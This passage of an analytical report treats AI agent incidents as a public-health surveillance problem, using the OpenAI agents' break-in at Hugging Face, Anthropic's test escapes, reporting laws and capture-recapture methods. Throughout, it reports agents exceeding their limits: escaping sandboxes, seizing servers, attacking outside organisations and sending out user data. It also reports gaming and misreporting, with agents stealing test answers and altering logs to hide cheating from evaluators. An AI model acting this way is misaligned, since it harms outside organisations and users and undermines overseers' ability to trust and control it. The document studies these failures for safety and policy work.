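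Hugging Face had logged more than 17,000 of the attacker's actions but still didn't know whose agents had attacked it or which model they used. OpenAI had the agents' own logs but didn't know the agents had attacked anyone, and on 17 July its staff contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the incident had affected OpenAI's data.

The two companies made the connection by comparing evidence. OpenAI's investigators found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on an outside service, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials. Hugging Face had also found the name of an OpenAI server during its own investigation.

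Some published accounts are unclear or inaccurate about this sequence. OpenAI (2026) wrote in its first public statement that its security team had discovered the activity "internally". This is true of the activity on OpenAI's own network, but the alert came three days after Hugging Face's announcement. Wheatley (2026), in *OpenAI unveils new framework for reporting 'AI misalignment'*, writes that OpenAI was unaware until Hugging Face informed it several weeks later, but the gap was nine days and OpenAI found evidence in its own investigation. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, dates the start of the attack to 9 July, when the agents took over another company's application and began to use it as a base.

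### Three signs before the break-in

In late May, an OpenAI team saw an agent using an internal server as a message board, and also saw cases of forbidden internet access. On 27 June, staff following up a security alert worked out that ExploitGym agents were using a server as a message board and as a route into the network. On-call staff advised that the run could continue. On 5 July, after the agents' activity crashed the server, investigators found that agents had gained administrator control of it. They rebuilt the server and fixed the weaknesses they knew of. The cybersecurity tests resumed on 7 July, but agents had regained internet access by the next day.

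According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the leaders responsible for the July response did not know about the message board or what the agents' messages implied. Under the CDC's 2004 framework, most of the delay fell between the alert and the decision to act, so a more sensitive detector would have done little to shorten it.

OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have led to a faster response. Whether the staff on call made a bad decision depends partly on how many similar alerts had turned out to be harmless. Letting the run continue was a normal choice if there had been a hundred that month, but is much harder to defend if there had been only two or three. A record of every alert and its outcome, which Buehler and colleagues recommend for health agencies, would give that number.

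Staff began to shut down the runs about five and a half hours after the alert of 19 July. In the meantime, agents gained administrator access to a group of OpenAI's research computers. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, summarises press reports of another escape on 20 September. OpenAI's monitoring flagged it within 15 minutes, but staff stopped the training run only two and a half hours later. In *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (2026), METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reports gaps it found in OpenAI's internal monitoring.

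### What logs offer that public sources do not

A developer's logs can cover every run on its systems, including uneventful ones, so they supply the denominator that the incident databases lack.

ExploitGym shows how much this can reveal. It has 898 tasks, and before the incident none of OpenAI's models had ever solved 198 of them. According to OpenAI, those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely as any other to come up:

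(93% / 198) / (7% / 700) ≈ 47

Nobody could have worked this out from news stories or screenshots. It also tells a developer which runs to watch most closely.

Staff can also apply a new case definition to old logs. After the break-in, OpenAI improved its automated monitors to better recognise the behaviour involved and went back over millions of earlier runs. It found that unauthorised messages between agents had become more common during one training run. If the same monitor scored the whole period, better detection can't explain that rise. The Loss of Control Observatory can also rescore old posts, but it can't recover mishaps that users never posted.

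However, test logs record agents in unusual conditions, so rates from safety tests are a poor estimate of what happens to ordinary customers. OpenAI later measured how often a model tried to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym, and found that the rate could fall more than 100-fold when the model ran with the software and standing instructions that ChatGPT uses.

### Anthropic's search of its own runs

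The news about OpenAI prompted Anthropic to check its own records. Its staff found that Claude models had broken into three organisations from supposedly sealed test environments, the first of them as early as April, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #78*, a newsletter. The review reportedly covered about 141,000 evaluation runs. Counting each break-in as one run gives:

3 / 141,000 = 2.1 per 100,000 runs, or about one in 47,000

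Three cases are too few to estimate the rate precisely. If the count follows a Poisson distribution, the 95% confidence interval for the long-run average is 0.62 to 8.8 cases, so the underlying rate could be anywhere from one in 228,000 runs to one in 16,000.

By 9 September Anthropic had disclosed a fourth break-in. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers all four. If the fourth was among the 141,000 runs, the original search missed at least a quarter of the cases, and the rate becomes 2.8 per 100,000, with a range of 0.8 to 7.3. If it came from other runs, those runs belong in the denominator too, and the rate could rise or fall. UK government testers reported another case, which is not among the four.

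The choice of denominator affects the rate more than the fourth case does. The models' instructions described the exercises as simulations, but a configuration error had connected the models to the real internet. Runs without a connection could not have harmed an outside organisation. If the error affected one run in 100 (an invented figure), the rate among the runs that could do harm would be 3 in 1,410, or about one in 470. The rate across all runs describes Anthropic's testing programme as a whole, while the rate among connected runs is closer to what would happen if the same models had internet access all the time.

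The three cases are also too few to reveal a trend soon. If another 141,000 runs produced six break-ins, the count would have doubled, but even with a constant rate, at least six of nine cases would fall in the second batch about a quarter of the time. Developers would get a more stable trend by also counting failed attempts, which should be more common.

Automated monitors could count attempts, but at such low rates most of their flags may be wrong. If a monitor caught every break-in but wrongly flagged one in 1,000 harmless runs, then in 100,000 runs it would flag about two real cases and 100 false ones, a positive predictive value of 2%. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, a guide for developers who build on its models, warns that such checks can miss problems and flag legitimate activity. A flag is therefore a suspected case until someone has reviewed it.

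### Records needed to explain an incident

Investigators can't tell from a rate why an agent went wrong. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* looks for causes in the system's design and training, the circumstances of the task, and the agent's errors of observation, understanding, decision or execution. Investigators need three groups of records to tell these causes apart.

| Records | Contents | What investigators can check |
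|---|---|---|
| Activity logs | Instructions, outside material the agent read, its written reasoning, its actions and the times | What the agent had in front of it and how it arrived at the harmful step |
| System documentation and access | Exact version, training methods, recent changes, settings and, in serious cases, the model itself | Whether training or an update caused the fault, and whether it happens again in a rerun |
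| Tool information | Which tools the agent had, its permissions, errors, and the state of each tool before and after | Whether the agent had more access than it needed, or a tool failed |

The account of the Hugging Face case draws on activity logs, training records and information about tools. In the logs, an agent wrote that attacking Hugging Face was "arguably unauthorized", so ignorance of the limits doesn't fully explain what happened. The training records showed that OpenAI's training process had rewarded an agent for stealing a hidden answer. The information about tools showed that many agents shared one set of credentials for the internal server, which made it easy for them to leave each other messages. Reading an agent's written reasoning calls for some caution, because it does not always reflect how the model arrived at its action.

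Much of this material is too sensitive to publish. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* recommends that an incident report give the agent's exact version, basic facts about its tools and a redacted log, and that developers keep the complete records for investigators who ask. The EU's AI Act already requires developers of general-purpose models to maintain some of this documentation.

Developers may delete logs before anyone asks for them. In 2025 Anthropic kept users' inputs and outputs for 30 days by default and for up to two years if it detected a violation of its rules, while some approved customers could arrange for no storage. According to Abraham and colleagues' curve, about 41% of the reports on self-driving cars in the AI Incident Database appeared more than 30 days after the incident. If incidents with agents surfaced equally slowly, many logs would already be gone. The paper suggests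 longer storage for riskier uses, such as agents that can spend money, even when nobody has reported a problem.

### What OpenAI has chosen to disclose

OpenAI's misalignment framework of 16 September is voluntary. It covers models that act without authorisation, coordinate with other models or evade oversight, according to CBS News' *OpenAI reveals 6 more incidents of "unexpected or concerning" AI behavior*. Fried and Sabin (2026) report in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* that the company was also introducing a new internal process for raising safety issues.

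OpenAI published the framework with six reports on behaviour from the previous six months. In Wheatley's summary, agents made up data, moved files onto the public internet without permission and hid mistakes from the people in charge. One report concerns GPT-5.6 Sol, which wrote reminders to itself. All six incidents involved systems still under development, so no customer could have made them public.

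The reports are useful as descriptions of new types of failure, but they can't show a trend because OpenAI selects the examples. If it published three reports one month and six the next, the difference could come from how many cases its staff had time to write up. To be usable as surveillance data, each report would need to state how many runs staff searched and how many similar cases they found.

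The six are also a tiny fraction of the cases under review. On 26 September, Axios reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were examining tens of thousands of episodes, many of them not yet public. According to Parekh, they include escapes from sandboxes, message boards, hijacked websites and attempts to evade monitoring. Some happened during red-teaming, in which staff deliberately try to make a model misbehave, and others in the real world.

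The figure of "tens of thousands" has no denominator or published case definition, so it doesn't show how common these episodes are. Thirty thousand episodes would be 1% of three million runs but 0.01% of 300 million. The total also combines deliberate provocations with spontaneous behaviour, and probably trivial acts with serious ones. It can't be compared with Anthropic's three break-ins, which all reached real organisations.

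A review of past logs uncovered harm that the people affected could hardly have noticed. On 25 September OpenAI disclosed dozens of incidents in which agents had sent data from its training and testing systems to outside websites. The data included 53 images that people had uploaded to ChatGPT. OpenAI said it could not notify those users.

### Reporting laws as case definitions

Like the rules for notifiable diseases, a legal duty to report sets a case definition, a deadline and an authority that receives the report. Three laws matter most for large AI developers, and an EU code of practice adds detail to one of them. The table describes them as of December 2026.

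| | In force? | What triggers a report | Deadline | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules for the most capable general-purpose models | Yes, since August 2025 | A "serious incident": death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental-rights law, or serious harm to property or the environment | "Without undue delay" | No duty to publish reports |
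| EU code of practice | Yes, for companies that signed it | The harms above, plus serious cybersecurity breaches | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for cybersecurity, 10 for a death, 15 for the rest | No duty to publish reports |
| California's SB 53 | Yes, since January 2026 | A "critical safety incident", of which there are four kinds | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Anonymised annual summaries from 2027 |
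| New York's RAISE Act | No, it takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Largely the same as in California | 72 hours | Annual reports from a new state office |

The European Commission has been able to enforce the EU rules with fines since 2 August 2026, according to TNW's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...* (2026). The code is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the Act.

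SB 53 defines four kinds of critical safety incident, three of which require actual harm: theft or alteration of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) that leads to death or injury, loss of control of a model that leads to death or injury, and harm from a catastrophic risk. "Catastrophic" means that a single incident kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. The fourth kind, which does not require harm, is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such deception, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

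These rules are narrow as case definitions. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, point out that a cyber breach that affected 10,000 people and caused documented psychological harm could fall below California's thresholds. They also find no provision in SB 53 for adding up small incidents with the same cause. EU rules require banks and other financial firms to add up such incidents, and set intermediate thresholds, such as 100,000 affected clients or a disruption of more than 24 hours.

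### Would the law have required reports?

The Hugging Face break-in fits the EU Act's own definition of a "serious incident" poorly. Nobody died, Hugging Face is not obviously critical infrastructure, and its staff found no tampering with public models. The strongest case for meeting the definition would rest on harm to property or exposure of personal data. The code's category for cybersecurity breaches fits much better. If OpenAI learned of its models' involvement on 20 July, a report would have been due by 25 July. OpenAI told the public on 21 July, so the deadline would have made little difference.

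The date on which a developer becomes aware of a breach matters more than the length of the reporting deadline. On 5 July, OpenAI's staff knew that agents had taken control of one of the company's servers. If that had counted as a serious breach, a report would have been due by 10 July, the day before agents got into Hugging Face. A regulator might not have reacted within a day, but the deadline would have forced someone senior at OpenAI to consider what the agents were doing.

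It is also unclear whether the EU Act applies. It exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, except for testing in real-world conditions. A model that OpenAI never intended to release carried out most of the attack. But GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released in July, also took part, and the agents' actions had real-world effects even though the test was supposed to be isolated.

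California's deception category may apply. OpenAI found that models sometimes tried to erase or alter their outputs and message logs to hide their cheating from the evaluator. ExploitGym tests hacking skills and was not designed to provoke such deception. A lawyer for OpenAI could still argue that hiding a stolen test answer does not show a higher risk of catastrophe. If the category applied from 20 July, a report would have been due by 4 August.

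The company's own procedures leave similar room for interpretation. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet the Californian and EU rules, covers released models, but it covers internal use only "in some cases", for risks that arise when a model gets round oversight. Staff have to decide whether an event qualifies as a safety incident, how severe it is, and whether any law requires a report. On 27 June the staff on call might have stopped at the first question, whether the event was a safety incident.

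The edits to the German wiki fall even further below the legal thresholds. They made some extra work for a moderator, which is not serious harm, and it is hard to call them deceptive when the agents posted openly. The European Commission still received an incident report about the wiki, which a narrow reading of the Act would not have required. SiliconANGLE reports that OpenAI acknowledged it had not publicly disclosed the episode. None of these laws clearly required it to. New York's deadline wouldn't have changed this, because the state's definition is close to California's.

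### Eight criteria for escalation

Gomez and colleagues, who assessed the law as it stood in April 2026, propose eight criteria for deciding when an incident needs international attention. The outcome is "escalate" if countries need to coordinate, "alert" if they should share information or offer support, and "discard" if no international response is necessary. The last two columns apply the criteria informally to the two OpenAI cases.

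| Criterion | Hugging Face | German wiki |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Did AI help cause the incident? | Yes | Yes |
| 2. Does an existing legal exclusion apply, such as for military use? | No | No |
| 3. Did it involve help with weapons of mass destruction, stolen model weights or a loss of developer control? | Probably, loss of control | Arguable |
| 4. Does it share a cause with earlier incidents? | Yes | Yes |
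| 5. Has recognised harm reached level 4 or 5 on a five-level scale? | Probably not | No |
| 6. Does containing it require several countries? | Partly | Little |
| 7. Has it done permanent damage with effects across borders? | No sign of it | No |
| 8. Was it a near miss that revealed a weakness elsewhere? | Yes | Yes |
| Result | Escalate | Alert, unless the third criterion applies |

The third criterion departs most from existing law because it requires no confirmed harm. It follows the World Health Organization's rule that a country must report even a single case of smallpox. On this reading, OpenAI could have issued at least an alert when agents first reached the internet despite its restrictions in late May, about six weeks before the break-in.

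Gomez and colleagues applied the criteria to ten incidents and rated five "escalate", two "alert" and three "discard". The OpenClaw agent's attack on the matplotlib maintainer was one of the alerts. Some results depend heavily on judgement. The researchers rated a wave of sexualised deepfakes and a pattern of psychological harm from chatbots "escalate" because of their severity, but also reported that neither reached level 4 in any single category of harm. They acknowledge that other assessors might decide differently.

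"Loss of developer control" also needs a more precise definition. If it includes every escape from a sandbox, the episodes now under review could produce thousands of escalations, more than any international body could investigate. If it covers only agents the developer cannot stop, the Hugging Face break-in might not qualify, because OpenAI did stop the agents once its staff understood what was happening.

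For harms that occur all the time, Gomez and colleagues suggest that developers report abnormal rises in the rate of a particular kind of event instead of each event, an approach close to the flu network's baseline. Developers would then report a sudden rise in sandbox escapes, but not minor episodes occurring at their usual rate. This approach needs a continuous count from each company, and OpenAI and Anthropic would first have to agree on what counts as an escape.

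## Whether minor incidents warn of serious ones

A count of sandbox escapes, deleted files and ignored instructions can give early warning only if a rise in such events tends to come before serious harm. A measure that gives this kind of warning is called a leading indicator, and the time between the warning and the harm is the lead time. Nobody has yet shown that minor incidents with AI agents predict serious ones. Aviation, mining and public health have tried similar indicators for much longer, with mixed results.

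### Pilots' reports

In October 1974, United Airlines pilots told their company about an incident that foreshadowed a crash two months later, but airlines had no way to share such information. That December, the crew of TWA Flight 514 misunderstood an instruction from air traffic control, descended too early on the way to Washington's Dulles airport and hit a mountain. All 92 people on board died. According to NASA (2021), the crash prompted the creation of the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA has run for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) since 1976.

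Pilots, controllers, mechanics and cabin crew can report anything they think compromised safety, apart from accidents and crimes, to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS). In return, the FAA waives fines and licence suspensions for most unintentional violations if the person reports within ten days. According to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, two analysts screen each report within five working days. If they find a hazard, they alert an organisation that can correct it, without naming the person who reported it. By the end of 2023, NASA had received 2,068,784 reports and sent 7,436 alerts, or one for every 278 reports.

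One alert in 2023 concerned a holding pattern that ran in different directions on the pilots' and controllers' charts, and the FAA promised to correct the charts. After another alert, Los Angeles airport said it would enlarge and move a painted X so that crews would not mistake closed pavement for a taxiway. A single credible report was enough to justify checking the chart or the paint, even without data on how often pilots had been confused.

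The number of reports is much less informative. The FAA advises against using it to determine trends, because people differ in their knowledge of the system and motivation to use it. NASA's *ASRS Database Online* adds that staff do not verify the reports. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, air traffic controllers' share of reports rose from about 1% to 10% after a new reporting channel opened for them. The rise was presumably due to the new channel rather than a matching increase in danger. Total reports also fell by 39% in 2020, when the pandemic grounded much of the world's fleet.

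Airlines now forward most of the aviation reports NASA receives. In its *Supporting Statement*, a 2025 filing, NASA expects 107,100 of 126,000 reports a year to arrive that way, so a change in a few companies' procedures could shift the total. Kumar and colleagues don't use their registry of agent incidents to estimate how common failures are, and they cite NASA's system as a precedent. Reports about agents can still reveal hazards, as Yue's report of the lost instruction did.

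### The accident triangle

Safety managers have often hoped to use minor events to predict and prevent serious ones. In a 1931 book, the American safety specialist Herbert Heinrich wrote that of every 330 accidents, 300 cause no injury, 29 cause minor injuries and one causes a major injury, according to Safety+Health's *Examining the foundation*. Drawn as layers, the numbers form a triangle. If the ratio were fixed, a manager could use the number of cuts and bruises to estimate the risk of a death, and could reduce that risk by preventing those minor injuries.

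Heinrich's original data are no longer available, so nobody can check the ratio. Critics also object that minor and fatal accidents often have different causes. Better gloves will prevent cuts in a warehouse but won't stop a forklift from crushing someone. Defenders reply that in many accidents, only luck determines the severity. A hammer that falls from scaffolding may miss everyone, bruise a shoulder or kill somebody. The evidence on causes is mixed. Wright and van der Schaaf found that minor and severe events had similar causes, while Saloniemi and Oksanen found different ones.

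*Examining Factors that Influence the Existence of Heinrich's Safety Triangle* (Yorio and Moore, 2018) tested whether minor events at a mine predict a death there the following year. The records covered 27,446 American mines from 2000 to 2012 and included 668 cases in which a mine had at least one death in a year. The table shows how much each additional event multiplied the odds of a death.

| Event in the previous year | On its own | Adjusted for hours worked and the other events |
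|---|---|---|
| Permanently disabling injury | 6.63 | 1.37 |
| Injury with lost or restricted workdays | 1.10 | 1.01 (not significant) |
| Other reportable injury | 1.19 | 1.01 (not significant) |
| Reportable event without injury | 1.08 | 1.02 |

Most of the apparent warning disappears after the adjustment, because large mines have more accidents of every kind. Yorio and Moore conclude that the triangle exists but that its shape depends on how one classifies accidents by severity. Their data give little support to a fixed ratio. The mines recorded 99,643 injuries with lost or restricted days but only 22,140 events without injury, partly because they have to report only certain kinds of such events.

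Those events include roof falls, fires and gas explosions, which can easily kill anyone caught in them. Mines that went on to have a death had 1.21 such events per 200,000 hours worked, compared with 0.18 at other mines, a nearly sevenfold difference. For injuries with lost or restricted days, the difference was only about twofold. This fits the defenders' argument about shared causes. However, some types of mine may have both more roof falls and more deaths, and the adjusted figures don't account for the type of mine.

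Even if minor incidents do predict serious ones, they may be of little use as an alarm. A death occurred in about one mine-year in 300, by a rough count from the published figures. If a warning sign tripled that risk, about 99 of every 100 flagged mines would still have no deaths in the next year. When Yorio and Moore tried intervals shorter than a year, they found no effect, because so few months had any accidents.

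### How Google Flu Trends failed

In November 2008 Google began using web searches to estimate the share of clinic visits that were for flu-like illness. It aimed to match the American flu network's published figure one to two weeks sooner. Its engineers compared 50 million common searches with the CDC's data for 2003 to 2007 and kept the 45 that matched best. With so many candidates, some will match for reasons unrelated to flu. Searches about high-school basketball followed the flu season closely, and the engineers had to remove them.

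*Reassessing Google Flu Trends Data for Detection of Seasonal and Pandemic Influenza* (Olson, Konty and colleagues, 2013) compared Google's flu estimates with a decade of health data. In spring 2009, a new pandemic virus arrived outside the usual flu season. Flu-like illness reached 14.3% of emergency-department visits in New York City, but Google's estimate for New York State peaked at 1.4%. Nationally, the model in use at the time detected about 3% of the excess illness.

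Google then revised the model using data from the pandemic. The new version's recalculated figures for that spring captured 94% of the excess illness. But in the winter of 2012–13 it overestimated the national peak, at 10.6% of visits when the true figure was 6.1%, and placed it three weeks late. By Olson and colleagues' threshold, it also put the start of the season eight weeks too early.

News coverage was one likely cause. *Social media*, a review of outbreak surveillance, attributes the overestimates partly to healthy people searching for symptoms after seeing coverage of a severe flu season. But the estimates were too high in 100 of the 108 weeks from August 2011, so coverage of one winter can't be the whole explanation. Google had also changed its search engine in ways that could alter what people searched for. It began suggesting related searches in 2011 and listing possible diagnoses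 for symptoms such as fever in 2012. Google stopped publishing the estimates in 2015.

The errors were easy to miss because the estimates still rose and fell with the flu. In 2012–13 they explained 90% of the week-to-week variation in the CDC figures (R² = 0.90) but greatly exaggerated the epidemic. News coverage and platform changes can also distort counts of posts about agents.

### Sewage as an early warning

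People infected with some viruses shed them into sewage, often before they see a doctor and even if they never feel ill. In Israel, which had been free of circulating wild poliovirus since 1988, a laboratory found the virus in sewage from the town of Rahat in 2013. According to *Modeling the spread of polio in an IPV-vaccinated population*, workers took the sample on 9 April and the result came 49 days later, on 28 May. Older samples showed that the virus had been present since February.

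Most Israeli children had received an injected vaccine that protects against paralysis but doesn't reliably stop the virus from spreading. *Lessons learned from the 2009–2010 H1N1 outbreak* recounts that the government reintroduced the oral vaccine and doctors recorded no case of paralysis from the outbreak. Nobody can prove that the campaign prevented any cases, because the injected vaccine alone might have been enough. But the alarm came before any known serious harm, and officials acted on it.

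COVID-19 offers better data on lead time. *Long-term wastewater surveillance of SARS-CoV-2* (Liabeuf, Toubiana and colleagues, 2026) analysed 345 sewage samples collected over more than five years in Montpellier, France. During the pandemic, the amount of virus in sewage changed 8 to 12 days before hospital admissions did. The lead varied from wave to wave, and in the first Omicron wave some measures of emergency care rose before the amount of virus in sewage did.

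Liabeuf and colleagues worked out these leads afterwards, by shifting the sewage data to give it anything from a 30-day lead to a 15-day lag and choosing the best match. Sewage led in 83% of the statistically significant matches, which is less impressive given that 65% of the possible shifts (30 of 46) were leads. The longest reported lead, 30 days before deaths, is also at the edge of the range they searched. They acknowledge that they did not test a true forecast.

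Other studies found shorter leads. In *Wastewater Monitoring During the COVID-19 Pandemic in the Veneto Region, Italy*, the sewage signal preceded hospital admissions by an average of 4.25 days. *Estimating the COVID-19 prevalence from wastewater* finds that the signal probably precedes positive tests by less than a week, with no significant advantage over rapid testing. A lead time measured for one signal, outcome and place therefore may not hold for another.

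### How to test an indicator

The sewage signal worked because the same infections produce the signal and the serious illness, and because nobody had to decide to report anything. Flu Trends depended on people's reasons for searching, which changed. A useful indicator needs to share a cause with the serious harm and be reported consistently. It also needs a known lead time long enough for someone to act, and few enough false alarms that people keep responding.

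Analysts can test whether an indicator has a reliable lead time, but only if they write down beforehand what they will count, the threshold for an alarm, how long each warning lasts and which later events qualify as serious. They then apply the rule each week to the data available at the time, without later corrections, and log every alarm. At the end, they compare the share of serious events that fell within a warning period with the share of time covered by warnings.

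Two events from 2026 show why it matters to choose the rule for what counts as a warning in advance. The Loss of Control Observatory's count peaked in March, and in April a Claude model broke into an outside organisation during a test. An analyst who chose the rule afterwards could present the peak as a month's warning. But in June, shortly before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, the count was about half its March peak. By including only one of the two break-ins, the analyst could reach whichever conclusion they preferred.

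Even an unbiased test needs more serious events than anyone would want to wait for. If warnings cover 20% of the year, each serious event has a 20% chance of falling within a warning period even when the indicator is unrelated to serious events. With a useful indicator, that chance might be 50%. The table shows how many events would have to fall within warning periods for the probability of getting that many by luck to be below 5%, and how often the useful indicator would reach that number.

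| Serious events observed | Number that must follow an alarm | Chance that the useful indicator passes |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 13% |
| 5 | 4 | 19% |
| 10 | 5 | 62% |
| 17 | 7 | 83% |

At two serious events a year, reaching 17 would take more than eight years, and by then both the agents and the indicator would have changed. The calculation also assumes that the events are independent. Several break-ins during similar cybersecurity tests may be closer to a single event, which would make the wait longer.

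False alarms would be common too. If each warning lasted four weeks, about 2.6 alarms would cover 20% of the year. If serious events happened once a year and warnings preceded half of them, roughly four in five alarms would be false. That might be acceptable if an alarm only led staff to review some logs, but not if it stopped all training.

Developers could get results sooner by testing the indicator on less serious, more frequent events, as Buehler and colleagues recommend for rare outbreaks. For example, they could check whether minor rule-breaking in a training run predicts that an agent will later take over a server without permission. This would be informative only if such takeovers have the same causes as the more serious events the indicator is meant to predict.

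### Which agent incidents share a cause?

Shaffer Shane and colleagues describe ignored instructions and evaded safeguards as precursors to more serious scheming, but whether they are precursors depends on their causes. The table gives some plausible links, along with facts that would weaken them.

| Minor incident | Serious event with a plausible common cause | What would weaken the link |
|---|---|---|
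| An agent keeps working after a stop order | Staff cannot stop an agent that is doing damage | The order arrived late, or the software dropped it |
| An agent raises its own permissions to finish a task | An agent breaks into another organisation's systems | Its instructions seemed to allow the change |
| An agent misreads a path and deletes a folder | An agent deletes a company's only copy of its records | Backups and narrow permissions prevent the larger loss |

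Ignoring a stop order is the most worrying of these, because a model that puts finishing its task ahead of a person's command might do the same when more is at stake. But in Yue's case, the orders may have reached the model too late. Engineers could check by rerunning the task and recording when each message reaches the model. If late delivery was the cause, the case would reveal a serious software defect but provide little evidence about whether the model would resist being stopped.

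A misread file path probably doesn't warn of loss of control, because the agent is still trying to do what its user asked. It may warn of larger accidents of the same kind. As with the falling hammer, luck can affect the damage, and so can the agent's access, so the same mistake might delete a folder of drafts or a whole drive. Deletions therefore need at least two counts, one for mistakes and one for cases where the agent had been told not to delete anything. The Replit agent's deletion of Lemkin's database belongs in the second.

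The strongest example of a precursor so far comes from inside one company, OpenAI, where staff saw three signs of trouble in the weeks before the agents got into Hugging Face. The last two involved agents taking the same test on the same network, which makes a common cause much more plausible than it would be for a mishap on a stranger's laptop. However, this is a single case that people know about because it ended badly, and nobody knows how many similar signs led to nothing.

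### Fewer reports from more capable agents

All of these indicators depend on more misconduct producing more reports. But a capable agent might hide what it does, so reports could fall even as incidents increase. If 1,000 incidents occur in a year and users notice 40% of them, there will be up to 400 reports. If 2,000 occur the next year and users notice only 15%, there will be at most 300.

OpenAI found evidence for this worry, as models sometimes tried to erase or alter their message logs to hide cheating. But many agents have misbehaved openly, including those that filled the German wiki with their messages. Shaffer Shane and colleagues also argue that monitoring what agents visibly do would still work if their written reasoning stopped being a reliable guide.

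An analyst who treats every rise in reports as growing danger and every fall as concealment will never find evidence of improvement. The test rule should therefore specify beforehand what result would count against concealment. Reports can also fall for reasons unrelated to safety. NASA warns that it would lose a great deal of aviation safety data if people who report incidents lost their legal protection, although flying would be no safer.

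Random audits could help distinguish concealment from improvement. Each year, a developer could examine a random sample of runs, using records that the agents can't alter, and count how many of the violations it finds had already been reported by users or automated monitors. If that share fell from 8 of 20 to 3 of 20, concealment would be one possible reason, although luck alone would produce a drop at least that large about 8% of the time. A larger sample would show whether the drop was due to luck, and reading the unreported runs would show whether the agents had tried to hide anything.

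## How much the sources overlap and what they all miss

The table rates the sources by the CDC's criteria. The last column adds who checks the cases and who can see them.

| Source | Sensitivity | Representativeness | Timeliness | Denominator | Checks and access |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | Under 9% for California crashes; unknown for agents | Favours newsworthy cases | Weeks to months | None | Human editors; public |
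| OECD monitor | Unknown, probably low | Many countries, but only news | Days | AI news stories, not use | Language models; public |
| Loss of Control Observatory | Unknown, but finds many cases the news databases lack | Mostly programmers on X | Posts in minutes, totals in weeks | None | Language model; totals and examples public |
| Agent Incident Registry | Unknown | Depends on what security researchers publish | Days to months | None | Curator and second reviewer; public |
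| Posts about open-source agents | Low for private losses | Enthusiasts who give wide permissions | Often a day | Downloads, a poor guide to use | Few checks; public |
| Quiet websites | High for bursts of edits on a watched site | Only agents that write to the web | Days, if someone is watching | Normal edits, but not agent runs | Anyone can read the posts |
| Developers' logs | Potentially high | One company's agents, often in tests | Minutes to months | Every run | Company staff; private |

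The fastest public sources are the least checked, and the source with the best denominator, developers' logs, is the least public.

The sensitivity column has no figures for agents because no complete record of harms exists. When epidemiologists lack a complete record, they can use the overlap between two incomplete lists to estimate how many cases both lists missed.

### Estimating the cases that nobody recorded

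The method, capture-recapture, comes from zoology. Suppose a zoologist catches 100 fish in a lake, marks them and puts them back. If 10 of the next 50 fish caught have marks, the first catch was probably about a fifth of the lake's fish, so the lake has roughly 500. Researchers have applied the same reasoning to people since 1949, according to *Completeness of hepatitis, brucellosis, syphilis, measles and HIV/AIDS surveillance in Izmir, Turkey*.

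*Coverage of the national surveillance system for human Salmonella infections, Belgium, 2016-2020* (Van Goethem, Van Den Bossche and colleagues, 2021) compared two lists of patients. One came from Belgium's national reference centre, which receives *Salmonella* samples that laboratories send voluntarily. The other came from a sentinel network of 38 to 47 laboratories that reports its cases every week.

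| | On the sentinel list | Not on the sentinel list | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the reference centre's list | 3,869 | 7,148 | 11,017 |
| Not on the reference centre's list | 679 | 1,254 (estimated) | 1,933 |
| Total | 4,548 | 8,402 | 12,950 |

The reference centre had 85% of the sentinel network's cases (3,869 of 4,548). If it also had 85% of all other diagnosed cases, its 11,017 patients imply a total of about 12,950. With *n1* and *n2* cases on the two lists and *m* on both, the formula is:

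estimated total = (n1 + 1)(n2 + 1) / (m + 1) − 1 = (11,018 × 4,549) / 3,870 − 1 ≈ 12,950

Adding and subtracting 1 hardly matters here, but it reduces bias when there are few cases, so *Legionnaires' disease*, another Belgian study, used this version. Van Goethem and colleagues could also check their result against a survey of nearly all the country's licensed laboratories, which put the reference centre's coverage in 2019 at 83%.

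Nobody has published the overlap between the Loss of Control Observatory and the AI Incident Database. Suppose that the database had 40 agent incidents from the five months in which the Observatory found 698, and that 12 were on both lists. (The 40 and the 12 are invented.) Then:

estimated total = (699 × 41) / 13 − 1 ≈ 2,200

The Observatory's sensitivity would be 698 / 2,200, or 32%, and the database's would be 1.8%. Together they would have 726 incidents and miss nearly 1,500. The estimate is rough because it is based on only 12 matches. The 95% confidence interval for the total runs from about 1,260 to 3,150 incidents, so the Observatory's sensitivity could be from 22% to 55%.

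### Where the calculation goes wrong

The formula assumes that the lists are independent, meaning that a case on one list is no more likely to be on the other. AI incident lists often break this assumption because they share material. Yue's deleted emails, for example, are in both the Observatory's data and the AI Incident Database. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) notes that this database and the similar AIAAIC rely mainly on news and trade media. Mengesha and colleagues expect the sources of the AI Incident Database and the OECD's monitor to overlap substantially. The OECD monitor also logged the Observatory's July total as an incident.

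When both sources draw on the same viral posts, the estimate of total incidents is too low. If 5,000 incidents had happened, the Observatory's 698 would be 14% of them. If the database's editors had found 20 of their 40 cases through viral posts on X, all 20 would probably be on the Observatory's list too, and about three of the other 20 would match by chance. With 23 matches, the formula would give roughly 1,190 incidents, and the Observatory's sensitivity would appear to be 59% instead of 14%.

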